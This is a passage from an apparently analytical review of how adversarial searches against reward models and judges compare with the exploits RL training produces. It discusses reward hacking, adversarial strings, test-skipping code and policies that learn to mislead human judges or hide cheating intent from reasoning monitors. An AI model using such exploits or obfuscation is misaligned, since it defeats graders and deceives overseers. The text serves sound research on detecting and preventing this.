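The difference adds up over a long answer. Suppose the generator's answers average 0.3 nats more surprisal per token under π0 than under the generator. Over 400 tokens, that is a KL divergence of 120 nats, even though each sentence reads normally. An attacker limited to 10 nats could not imitate this generator. Much of that distance may be irrelevant to the exploit, because a policy can use the same trick in its own words. An invented quotation from an official, for example, would work in many styles. But if the reward depends on the generator's particular style, the policy would have to move far from π0 to earn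 it.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including both of TOMPA's targets, and found that they reward or penalise text according to how closely it resembles the writing style of specific language models. On average, this resemblance explained only about 1% of the variance in how the reward models ranked responses. For individual language models, it explained 4% to 16%, which corresponds to correlations of 0.2 to 0.4. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models rank the outputs of the language model they were built from, or of its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models do.

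A search that compares a strong model's text with the policy's normal answers could therefore treat the reward model's preference for the strong model's style as an exploit. It could also miss a real exploit because the reward model gives that style low scores. Wang and colleagues reduce the problem by comparing each rewrite with its own original, but a rewriter may still leave traces of its style in the parts it edits. GPT-5 mini's rewrites gained the most reward for 12 of the study's 17 candidates, about twice as many as expected if the three rewriters were interchangeable. The reward model may prefer GPT-5 mini's style, or GPT-5 mini may make bolder edits. Requiring the rewriters to agree protects against a quirk of one of them, but not against a style that all three share and the policy lacks.

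Developers can't easily remove this sensitivity from the reward model either. Fein and colleagues tried a simple repair for several biases. They averaged the reward model's activations over examples with a feature and over examples without it, and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. They then removed that direction from the activations before the model computed its score. This worked for biases about length, expressions of uncertainty and answer position, but sycophancy and style sensitivity were harder to remove.

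Some exploits are simple enough that a test with fixed templates finds them as well as a strong language model would. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of correct answers, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. A policy can exploit this by leaving out the hedge, which requires no unusual text or particular style.

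For features that depend more on the writer, a developer could replace the six-model mixture in Wang and colleagues' search with samples from π0, so that the proposing model looks for differences among answers the policy really gives. The rewriter could remain a stronger model, since it has to follow an instruction precisely and a small supervised model may do that badly. This would not fix the triple-spacing problem, because variations after the first round can still lead to features that π0 never writes.

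## Do restricted searches find the exploits that training finds?

Precision and recall measure how well a search predicts training. Precision is the share of the search's exploits that training also finds, so a developer using a low-precision search spends time on exploits that would never have appeared in training. Recall is the share of training's exploits that the search found. When it is low, training produces exploits that the developer had no warning of.

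Suppose a search returns 20 kinds of exploit. Training runs against the same reward model later develop 8 kinds, 5 of which were on the search's list. Precision is 5/20, or 25%, and recall is 5/8, or 63%. Now suppose that repeating the search with a fluency restriction removes 12 kinds from the list, only one of which training develops. The new list has 8 kinds, of which training develops 4, so precision rises to 50% and recall falls to 50%. The restriction is worthwhile if the lost exploit is mild, but the longer list is more useful if that exploit accounts for most of the bad responses in training.

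A search and a training run almost never produce the same long response word for word, so someone has to sort responses into categories, and the choice of categories affects both numbers. An answer without punctuation and an answer with too many bullet points match if the category is "odd formatting", but not if the categories are narrower. Recall also depends on which exploits people notice. A calculation made before OpenAI's staff spotted the goblin metaphors would have left them out of the total.

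No published study appears to report both precision and recall for a learned reward model. The available evidence covers one or the other, usually for only a few exploits. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in the automatic graders used in reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics and code. Nearly all the error rates in the survey come from fixed sets of outputs. Gupta and Joshi suggest that such tests may understate how often a policy finds exploitable errors, but note that nobody has measured this directly in reinforcement learning.

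### A working exploit may never appear in training

Researchers can study precision without a search by planting exploits in the reward and checking which ones a policy learns. Every planted exploit is known to be real, so precision falls short only when the policy fails to learn some of them.

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes a small version of this test. The company trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for 100 steps to write stories about an ancient forest, with a hidden reward for using one particular word. Each word had its own run. The table gives the share of stories that contained each word before training and the number of training steps until half of them did.

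| Rewarded word | Share before training | Steps to reach half of all stories |
|---|---|---|
| whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

If an exploit counts as found once half of the responses use it, a list of these six words has a precision of 50% at step 20 and 83% at step 50. The remaining word, "Tuesday", would probably have qualified soon after the run ended. A precision figure therefore means little without the length of the run. Prime Intellect concludes that no rarity threshold is safe and that rare hacks only take longer to emerge. But even "Tuesday" appeared in about one story in 640 before training, so the experiment doesn't test exploits that a policy would never sample.

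Policies also leave some exploits unused in longer runs on harder tasks. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on scores from a language-model judge that follows a written list of criteria. They added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature. The four features were specific words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular output structure. Each run used one feature, and they tested every feature on an instruction-following dataset and a dataset of health questions.

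The policy learned to exploit the planted feature in six of the eight runs, so a perfect list would have had a precision of 75%. It never learned to use blessings on the instruction-following data or the rewarded structure on the health data, although it exploited each feature on the other dataset. The researchers suspect that these behaviours were too rare in those settings, and that the policy might have found them with many more steps.

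In the six runs with hacking, it began between step 68 and step 478. To explain this range, Wang, Hao and colleagues used the first 60 steps, before any hacking, to calculate an odds ratio: the odds that a successful answer has the rewarded feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful answer has it. On the instruction-following data, the rewarded words had a ratio of 1.09 and hacking began at step 116, while self-praise had a ratio of 0.53 and hacking began at step 478. A feature that tends to occur in good answers becomes more common as the policy learns the task, which gives training more chances to reinforce it. Ranking exploits only by their reward would not reveal this difference, because the bonus was the same in every run.

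### An attacker trained to make two reward models disagree

Adv-RM is one of the few attacks whose developers compared its output with that of an over-optimised policy. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, start the attacker from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a standard chat model, and train it with reinforcement learning on the scores of two reward models. One is the target, r̂₁. The other, r̂₂, provides a second opinion. The attacker's reward for response y to prompt x is

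r̂₁(x, y) − λ · r̂₂(x, y) if r̂₁(x, y) > T(x), and r̂₁(x, y) − C otherwise.

T(x) is the average target score of the starting model's answers to the prompt. The constant C makes every response that scores below T(x) earn less than any response that scores above it. The researchers normalized the scores of both reward models to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and tried 8, 10 and 12 for λ.

These weights make the attacker's goal very different from that of an ordinary policy. With λ = 10 and a threshold of 0, a response that scores 0.5 on the target and −3 on the second model earns 30.5 points, while one that scores 3 on the target and 0 on the second model earns only 3. A policy trained on the target alone would strongly prefer the second response. Once a response passes the threshold, the attacker gains far more by lowering its score on the second model than by raising its score on the target.

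Adv-RM's attacker has no KL penalty. Bukharin and colleagues include one when they describe ordinary RLHF, but not in the attacker's objective or the training settings they list. The attacker stays near normal text only because of its starting point and because it must sample every response before learning from it. Adv-RM therefore restricts the search less than the KL-regularised Hacker of Beigi and colleagues, but much more than TOMPA, whose mapping produces gibberish from the first step.

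An attack succeeds if the target reward model prefers the attacker's response to a comparison response while a better judge prefers the comparison. In a synthetic setting, the target was an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and the judge, or gold reward, was a 70-billion-parameter reward model. On the training prompts, Adv-RM succeeded 99% of the time. A policy over-optimised by training for three times as many steps as gave the best performance succeeded 8% of the time. When success also required the gold score to be at least 1.96 standard deviations below the average for ordinary answers, the rates were 93% and 3%.

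The researchers then attacked three leading reward models. Four people judged 50 samples per method without knowing which method had produced each response. Two language models judged responses to 128 prompts and had to prefer the same response whichever order the two were shown in. Each cell gives Adv-RM's success rate, then the over-optimised policy's.

| Target reward model | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
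|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% / 20% | 99% / 32% | 99% / 14% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% / 24% | 71% / 7% | 24% / 3% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% / 18% | 76% / 23% | 82% / 19% |

The human rates have standard errors of 5 to 6 points, except for the perfect score, so the gaps are far too large to be due to chance. The judges disagree most about the 70-billion-parameter target, where people counted 83% of the attacks as successful and Llama 405B counted 24%. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that adversarial text can also fool language-model judges, which would make those judges' success rates too low.

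### Why a high success rate is weak evidence about training

The examples suggest that the two methods produce different kinds of bad response. The success rates don't capture this difference because they measure only how often each method produces a bad response with a high score. Against the Skywork model, the attacker learned to repeat the prompt. Against the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model, it put gibberish in the middle of long answers, and against the 340-billion-parameter one, it left out punctuation. The over-optimised policy in the synthetic setting, by contrast, often wrote good answers with minor quirks such as too much formatting.

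None of the attacker's three exploits matches the one quirk that the researchers name, but this doesn't establish that precision and recall are zero, because the quirk comes from a different reward model and is only an example. Nobody sorted the two sets of responses into kinds and counted the overlap. The over-optimised policy may also have found few exploits for the attacker's to match. By human judgement, the policy succeeded 18–24% of the time on the three leading models, while an attack that only swaps words for synonyms succeeded 13–20% of the time. Some of these successes may be disagreements between the judge and the reward model over two answers of similar quality.

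The attacker's high success rate depends on both the weighting of the two reward models and the threshold. Under the strict criterion, it fell from 93% to 16% when the researchers weighted the models equally, and to zero when they removed the threshold. The weight on the second model, λ, is also the clearest difference between the attacker's objective and ordinary training. An attacker with λ = 0 would be an ordinary policy, and the over-optimised policy, which was trained without a second model, succeeded 3% of the time.

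Searches that treat disagreement between reward models as a sign of low quality also favour extreme responses. In the synthetic setting, the correlation between disagreement and gold reward was −0.70 among the attacker's responses but only −0.05 among ordinary answers. Disagreement therefore helps identify bad answers far from normal text but gives almost no information about those close to it, where a policy spends most of its training. An answer with slightly too much formatting may score well on both reward models, so the attacker has no incentive to produce it. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses responses that all its reward models overrate.

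Attacks on one Nemotron model also did not transfer to another, and attacks on the Skywork model transferred only weakly. A developer would therefore have to attack the same reward model that the planned training run will use.

### Did the attacks anticipate later hacking?

Bukharin and colleagues next used the attacks to repair reward models. They labeled each attack as the rejected response and paired it with an above-average answer that the starting model gave to the same prompt. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the repaired model stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained with ordinary RLHF. The full procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

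The attacks may have included the exploits that the policy would otherwise have learned, so that the repaired reward model already penalised them. Or they may have acted as general regularisation, by teaching the reward model to give low scores to anything unlike an ordinary answer. That would slow down many kinds of hacking, including kinds that the search never found. Only the first explanation would be evidence that the search finds the same exploits as training.

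The best evidence for regularisation is a baseline called RRM, which adds training pairs made from random answers to other prompts. These answers are fluent but plainly wrong for the prompt, and finding them takes no search. In the synthetic test, they had a success rate of zero as attacks. Yet training on them delayed hacking enough for the researchers to call RRM "quite a strong baseline". A reward model can evidently become harder to exploit by training on examples that did not fool it.

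Other results are similar. Beigi and colleagues found that retraining on Adv-RM examples also reduced sycophancy, although exploits such as repeated prompts and missing punctuation have little to do with agreeing with a mistaken user. Adv-RM may have found different exploits in their reward model, however. Tamber and colleagues' hardened reward models produced slightly better policies, although readable edits still fooled a smaller version. Those policies also tended to drift less. If the same happened with Adv-RM, part of the delay in steps could be because each step changed the policy less.

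Training with Adv-RM examples was much more stable than with RRM, which is one good argument that the search anticipates the exploits training would find. The search must have added something that RRM's random answers lack, but that need not be examples of later hacking. By construction, the reward model overrates every attack, so each one gives it a larger error to correct than a random answer that it already scores low. Bukharin and colleagues also found that adding many more than 1,000 attacks made the final policy worse, probably because the attacks were not very diverse.

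Repairing one reward model with attacks found on another could separate the two explanations, because the attacks hardly transfer between models. If this delayed hacking as much as repairing a model with its own attacks does, the benefit would be general. If the delay mostly disappeared, the repair must depend on attacks that target the model's own weaknesses, which would make anticipation more plausible.

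The same question arises with a more fluent search. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a language-model judge on the short, low-perplexity strings from their search, then trained policies against it. According to Gupta and Joshi, this reduced the average number of false positives during training (wrong answers that the judge accepted) from 655 to 42 over ten seeds. It also prevented all eight collapses that the original judge's false positives had caused. But 88% of the policies' false positives were empty outputs, which are unlike strings that a search assembles token by token. Unless the fine-tuning data also included near-empty responses, the judge probably became stricter in general. A fresh search still found strings that fooled the fine-tuned judges 8.75% to 31% of the time, so the fine-tuning hadn't removed the weakness that the search targets.

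### A token search that missed an empty sentence

*Reward Under Attack* gives a more direct comparison because it reports both a search and a training run against the same reward models. These were process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution. The two Skywork models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, estimate at each step the chance that the solution will succeed, and the last step's score is the reward. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model looks for the first mistake, so its reward is the lowest score of any step. The problems came from AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition.

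The researchers first edited existing solutions with GPT-4o. Rewording a step or changing its length lowered the average reward by at most 0.04. When GPT-4o inserted a false assumption, the average fell by 0.78 for the Qwen model but by only 0.15 for the larger Skywork model. Deleting the question lowered the Qwen model's average by only 0.07, so its scores could hardly have depended on whether a solution answered the question.

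They then searched for tokens that would raise the reward of flawed solutions. The search gave each position a probability for every token in the vocabulary and adjusted these probabilities using the reward model's gradients. A growing penalty on uncertainty forced each position to a single token. The objective did not reward fluency, but the strings found for the Skywork models typically consisted of connectors such as "Therefore" and formatting tokens.

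Finally, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on scores from the smaller Skywork model, and another on scores from the Qwen model. The search columns give the average reward on the eight solutions used in the search, taking the best result from 1, 50 or 100 tokens.

| Process reward model | Flawed solutions | With inserted tokens | Policy's reward after training | Policy's accuracy |
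|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion | 0.24 | 0.95 | above 0.8 | 4% at most |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 0.29 | 0.35 | not trained | – |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.66 | 0.44 | 1.0 | 0% |

On the smaller Skywork model, both the search and training showed that the reward was easy to exploit. The 100-token string also worked on eight solutions to problems from the following year, raising their average reward from 0.31 to 0.92. Training also reached a high reward, though hardly any of the answers were correct.

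To measure how much of the policy's gain came from style, the researchers reworded its solutions to new problems while keeping the mathematics the same. The average reward was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after it and 0.472 after rewording, so rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. Little of the other 57% came from better mathematics, since accuracy on the training problems never rose above 4%. The inserted connectors and the policy's style both suggest that the reward model favours text that sounds mathematical. But the researchers did not check whether the policy used the same words as the search, so the results point to a shared weakness, not necessarily the same exploit.

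The rewording result also shows that a test on ordinary text can miss a stylistic exploit. Rewording normal solutions barely changed the scores, but rewording the trained policy's solutions lowered their scores by more than a quarter. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier test used the larger Skywork model.

For the Qwen model, the search failed to raise the reward at any length, yet training reached a perfect score within 100 steps. The policy ended up answering every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence is fluent and contains no mathematical error, but it does nothing to solve the problem.

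The search could not have found this exploit because it only inserted tokens between the question and the solution. The researchers chose that position because text after the first mistake would not have influenced this model. Suppose a flawed solution has steps that score 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.7, so its reward is the lowest score, 0.1. The inserted tokens could change how the model read those steps, but they couldn't remove the one that scored 0.1. A policy writes the whole response, so it can leave out every step that might contain an error and write a single harmless step, whose score becomes the reward.

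The search may have failed because it kept the flawed solution in place, rather than because its outputs lacked fluency. A search with a perplexity penalty would probably have failed too under that constraint, while an unrestricted search over whole responses might well have found a very short answer. *Reward Under Attack* changes the format and the fluency together, so its results cannot show which mattered more. The format also mattered for Li and colleagues, whose strings worked far better as whole responses than as additions to a wrong solution. The policies trained against their judge also dropped the solution, mostly by writing nothing.

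Training against another judge led to a similar collapse. Gupta and Joshi report that in the training run behind *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 94% of the policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". As a complete response, that phrase makes some large open models accept wrong answers 60–90% of the time. In all three cases, the exploit was either a short response that a chat model could easily write or no response. A fluent search would have a good chance of finding such exploits if it scored short complete responses sampled from π0, but not if it only edited long ones.

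The token search also has weaknesses. Averages over eight solutions are unstable. Without any inserted tokens, the Qwen model gave one set of eight an average of 0.66 and the other 0.29. The search also did worse than inserting nothing, so it may have been too weak to show what tokens in that position could achieve. Finally, two training runs are a small sample for judging the search's predictions, which succeeded once and failed once.

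The problems' difficulty probably also made hacking more likely. AIME problems are far too hard for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, so it had little chance of raising its reward by solving them. In one of Prime Intellect's experiments, a policy learned the hidden word in 38 steps when the real task was almost impossible, and in 77 steps when it could gradually improve at it. A policy that could solve some of the problems might have taken longer to find the empty sentence, even with the same reward model.

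### Predicting which exploits will emerge

A search could also predict which kinds of exploit a model is starting to learn, before they become common. *Reward hacking indicators*, from the research group EleutherAI, describes a test of this kind, though the models learned from examples instead of reinforcement learning. EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b on coding problems whose checkers had deliberate flaws, such as one that let a solution interfere with the checker. Each problem included a hint about its flaw, and the fine-tuning examples covered different kinds of flaw from those in the evaluation.

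The search looks for natural openings that lead the model to cheat. The researchers train a copy of the model, the donor, on cheating solutions that contain no reasoning. The donor then writes its own reasoning for each problem, and the first few words become the opening for the model under study, which writes the rest. The researchers use the openings that lead to cheating, and how probable each one is, to estimate how often the model would cheat unprompted. They then check whether the estimate is rising.

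The evaluation covered 16 cases, each a combination of a model and a kind of exploit. In six of them, the exploit rate later exceeded 10%. The score is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen case from these six ranks above a randomly chosen one from the other ten. Random guessing scores 0.5. The donor's openings scored 0.90 using the first two training checkpoints and 1.00 using the first three. Openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had seen the problem and an example of a successful exploit, scored 0.27 and 0.52.

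The poor score for Claude's openings fits the problem with generators described in the previous section. A strong general model writes plausible reasoning about cheating, but the model under study rarely phrases it that way or continues from it to an exploit. At the first checkpoint, 0.5% of Claude's five-word openings led to an exploit, compared with 4.1% of the donor's. The model under study was also much more likely to write the donor's openings.

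EleutherAI calls this prediction task unrealistically easy. Of the ten cases in which the exploit did not take hold, eight came from models that had not trained on any exploits, so a method could score well by detecting which models had trained on exploits. Only two cases tested whether the method could tell which exploits would fail to take hold in a model that was learning to cheat. It got both right, but that is too few to support a conclusion.

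The estimates of how often the model cheated were much worse than the ranking. At the earliest checkpoints, they were 100 to 100,000 times too low, because the search used openings that lead the model to think about cheating from the start, while most early exploits happened without any such plan. The researchers checked the reasoning behind real exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". At one checkpoint, 62.5% of 56 exploits contained none of these words. At a later checkpoint, the share had fallen to 16.7% of 192 exploits. The model first cheated by accident while reasoning normally, and only later cheated on purpose.

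## Which exploits does a fluent search miss?

A search limited to fluent text can miss an exploit for several reasons. Training may lead the policy to write text outside the limit. The exploit may depend on a single decision that π0 almost never makes. The judge may approve the exploit, so the search discards it. The developers may also change the policy or the reward model after the search, making its results out of date. Loosening the limit helps mainly with the first problem, and even then it adds many candidates that no policy will write.

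### When training leaves fluent text behind

The best-known case comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), in which Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained policies to summarise Reddit posts and compared them at increasing KL divergence from the starting model. People preferred the summaries of lightly optimised policies to the starting model's. With more optimisation, the reward model predicted further improvement while people liked the summaries less and less. One over-optimised summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". A reader can follow it, but a search with a strict perplexity limit would probably reject it.

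*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo have since dropped the KL penalty, which holds a policy near π0, for tasks with rule-based rewards, while the Kimi team kept it for stability. The same researchers tested training without the penalty when the grader is a language model. They trained two Qwen2.5 policies on school mathematics problems, using a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that saw the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. The table gives the policies' accuracy on new problems.

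| Policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, the smaller policy's judge scores rose sharply, but its accuracy peaked early and it filled its answers with brackets and invented HTML tags. The larger policy ended up far worse than before training. The gradient penalty gave the best accuracy, although it discourages large policy gradients and does nothing to keep the policy near π0. A run without a KL term therefore does not necessarily end in odd text.

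A weak KL penalty can also let a policy drift far from its starting point. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a 410-million-parameter policy with a KL weight of 0.0001, so a divergence of 200 nats subtracts only 0.02 points from the reward. In their first round of training, gold reward collapsed beyond about 200 nats. Best-of-1,000 sampling reaches at most 5.9 nats, so it would produce very little of the text that such a policy writes.

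A perplexity limit would let more of this text through, because it averages surprisal over the answer. If a 200-token answer has a perplexity of about 4 under the policy, a divergence of 200 nats raises it only to about 11 under π0, which would pass most cutoffs.

Drift can also shorten answers while leaving their wording normal. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), lowering GRPO's KL weight produced shorter answers, some with no reasoning, that still earned a positive reward. In the first GRPO run in *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026), answers also shrank towards the minimum length as the KL divergence grew, and the reward rose briefly before collapsing. Raising the minimum length stabilised the run and kept the divergence close to zero. A fluent search can find this exploit, provided it scores short, complete answers.

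Loosening the limit helps when the planned run will drift far from π0, but it also lets the search go further in every direction. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the same point about training, where a KL penalty controls how far the policy moves but not which way. Suppose a strict search returns 50 candidates, 10 of which training would develop, and a loose search returns the same 50 plus another 1,000, of which training would develop only 5. A developer with time to check 100 candidates would find all 10 with the strict search, but only one or two in a random sample from the loose one. The limit should therefore be about as loose as the planned run's.

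### Odd wording that earns no reward

Text can be unlikely under π0 without getting a higher reward, and a search that excludes such text misses no exploits. The rewording test from *Reward Under Attack* can show whether odd wording raised the reward, because the score falls after rewording if it did.

Writing in the wrong language can earn reward. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to translate English into Chinese, with one reward for translation quality and another for readability. The share of outputs that were not in Chinese rose from 14.7% to 68.7%. In a similar experiment with Japanese, one output was a sentence in plain English. It scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for quality, while a real translation scored 0.40 and 0.69, so the English sentence had the higher total.

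A fluent search would find this exploit easily, because the untrained model already answered in the wrong language about one time in seven. The search would miss it only if its fluency limit counted English as disfluent in a Chinese task. When the researchers added a large penalty for non-Chinese output, the share of answers in the wrong language fell to 1.2%.

The evidence on reasoning models is harder to interpret. These models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and developers often train them on whether the final answer is correct. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) tested 14 models on difficult science questions. Every reasoning model except the Claude models sometimes filled its reasoning with random words and foreign characters, then answered in normal prose. DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek trained R1 from, almost never did this,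 so Jose suspected reinforcement learning was the cause.

Jose also tested whether the illegible text was useful by cutting off one model's reasoning where it became illegible and forcing an answer. This raised the number of wrong answers from the model, QwQ, by 36%. But across 100 attempts at each question, legibility had almost no correlation with correctness (0.061 on average). The illegible text helped the model, but apparently no more than readable reasoning would have.

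The results for R1 later proved unreliable. *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, a research note on the forum LessWrong, describes the same test with a different company hosting the model. The share of highly illegible responses fell from 20.3% to zero, and the share of wrong answers from 40.3% to 28.8%. The first host had probably served a damaged copy of R1. Jose accepted the criticism and tentatively thinks the QwQ results depend less on the host. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) note that researchers also disagree about whether mixing languages within the reasoning affects performance.

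*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes more controlled experiments, in which researchers trained small reasoning models on mathematics. When they combined a high sampling temperature, which makes improbable tokens more common, with a bonus for varied output, several runs kept or improved their accuracy while gibberish accumulated in the text. The reasoning needed for the answer remained readable between the strange tokens, and the gibberish did not appear to help. The runs with a lower temperature or no bonus produced little or no gibberish.

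In other runs, the researchers gave the KL term the opposite sign, so the policy earned reward for moving away from π0. The policy often solved the problem correctly and then added hundreds of repeated symbols. Those symbols earned reward from the KL term, not from the grader, so an attack on the grader alone would correctly exclude them.

### One rare decision in an ordinary program

Some exploits consist almost entirely of ordinary text. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes two that a reasoning model learned while training on coding tasks. In one, the model's program exited with a success code before all the tests had run. In the other, the program raised an exception that made the testing framework skip the tests. Both worked across the training environments, and neither requires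 strange code, since programs often exit early and test suites often skip tests.

Such a decision barely changes perplexity. Suppose a 2,000-token program has an average surprisal of 0.3 nats per token, and π0 would start an early-exit line at some point in it with a probability of 10⁻⁴. The first token of that line has a surprisal of 9.2 nats, and the rest of the line is about as predictable as the code around it. The program's perplexity rises from 1.350 to 1.356, and even a 20-token window around the line has a perplexity of only 2.1. Neither a perplexity limit on the whole text nor one on each window would reject the program.

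The search misses the exploit because it rarely samples it. A batch of 1,000 programs from π0 has a 9.5% chance of containing at least one early exit. A training run of 59,000 responses, the average in SimHack, has a 99.7% chance, and once the exploit has earned a reward, training can amplify it. Searches that swap one token at a time are also likely to get stuck, because a half-finished exit command is usually a syntax error that fails every test.

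A search that attacks each prompt separately can also miss exploits that spread between prompts. *Wrong the Same Way*, a 2026 study of training with automatic checkers, compares a single policy trained on all prompts with a separate policy for each prompt. In one setting, the shared policy's share of hacks rose from 5.1% to 100%, and its accuracy fell from 92.6% to zero. With separate policies, the share of hacks stayed below the starting model's. Presumably, a trick that succeeds on one prompt becomes more likely on the others when the same model answers them all.

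The study also found that, in a setting where training reduced hacking by about 10 percentage points, raising the KL penalty's weight to 0.3 cancelled the reduction and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model's mixture of correct answers and hacks. An attacker with a strong penalty will therefore tend to reproduce the hacks that are already likely under π0, even if training would end up with a different mixture.

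Loosening the fluency limit does not help, because the limit never excluded these programs. Raising the sampling temperature can do harm. At a temperature of 2, the sampler takes the square root of every token's probability and rescales the results, which makes the early exit about 100 times as likely, raising its chance to roughly 1%. But suppose that each of the 2,000 tokens also has a 10⁻⁴ chance of being a mistake that breaks the program. At the normal temperature, 82% of programs contain no such mistake. At a temperature of 2, the average program contains 20, so almost none will run.

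Drawing more samples at the normal temperature would help, as would asking a model for ways to pass the tests without solving the problem. That request makes the rare decision common and leaves the rest of the program intact. It also produces tricks that the policy would never try, so a developer still has to separate out the likely ones. EleutherAI's experiment shows how hard this can be, since most of the early exploits there happened without any plan to cheat.

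### When the judge approves the exploit

A convincing wrong answer can fool the judge as well as the reward model, and the search then discards it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured how often wrong answers fool human judges.

The researchers used two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program. They trained policies with ordinary RLHF, using two different reward models for the questions. For the programs, the reward was passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people check code with a few simple tests.

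People then judged 250 questions per task without knowing which model produced each response. They had three minutes per question and ten per program, and earned more for correct judgements. In the table, the error rate is the share of judgements that were wrong, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong responses that people accepted. Each cell gives the rates before and after RLHF.

| Task and training reward | Error rate | False-positive rate |
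|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model from judgements on the same task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model from chatbot users' preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, human judges approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the responses, although the responses were barely more likely to be correct. The flawed reward probably caused this, since policies that Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness misled people much less often when they were wrong. The judges also spent at least as much effort on the trained policies' responses.

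The trained policies argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. Their programs used fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so people relied on tests instead of reading the code. Some incorrect programs passed all of the three to five tests a judge wrote.

These judges had three minutes to check passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, and even before RLHF they were wrong more than 40% of the time when choosing between two answers. With more time, they would probably miss fewer exploits. The increase in wrong answers they accepted still matters for a search, because it shows that the judges get worse as the policy improves its reward. Of 100 wrong answers, the judges would have rejected 59 before training with the task-specific reward model but only 35 after it. A search that depends on them would miss the other 65, which are also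 the most convincing.

Automatic detectors face similar difficulties. Wen and colleagues tested a probe on a model's internal activations. In earlier work, such a probe had detected deliberately planted bad code almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance on the incorrect programs that arose from ordinary RLHF. Baker and colleagues had a second model read the policy's reasoning, which often contained explicit plans to cheat. When they trained the policy to avoid suspicious reasoning, it could learn to hide its intention and keep cheating. Beigi and colleagues' Auditor did better, but on known kinds of exploit for which it had training examples.

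Using a second reward model as the judge, as Adv-RM does, helps only if the two models make different mistakes. If each model accepts 30% of exploits, both accept 9% when their errors are independent and 30% when their errors are identical. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) found that combining several reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the models made similar errors on some exploits. Wolf and colleagues found that averaging the scores of reward models from successive rounds of training was hardly better than using the latest one alone, at least for small reward models.

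A looser fluency limit would make this problem harder to see. The search would return more gibberish, which the judge easily rejects, so its success rate would rise while the convincing exploits still went undetected. Dropping the judge would leave those exploits mixed in with correct answers. Suppose a search returns 1,000 high-scoring answers, 100 of them wrong, and the judge approves all the correct answers and 65 of the wrong ones. The 35 rejected answers are all exploits. The other 965 contain 65 more, about one in 15, and finding them means checking all 965 by a more reliable method. That is practical on tasks with known answers, which is how Wen and colleagues could measure the errors.

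### Later training rounds and repairs

Developers often repeat RLHF, and each round can make an earlier search obsolete. Wolf and colleagues simulated four rounds. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a large gold reward model chose the better answer in each pair. The researchers trained a new, much smaller proxy reward model on these choices, then trained a policy against it. The most reliable method combined the preference data from all rounds and restarted the policy from the original supervised model each time. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed, with little further improvement after the third round, but some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

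The reward model is replaced between rounds, so a list of exploits from the first round is out of date by the second. Some of those exploits will have stopped working because the new preference data includes answers from the policy that used them. Some over-optimisation remains, so there would still be exploits for a new search to find.

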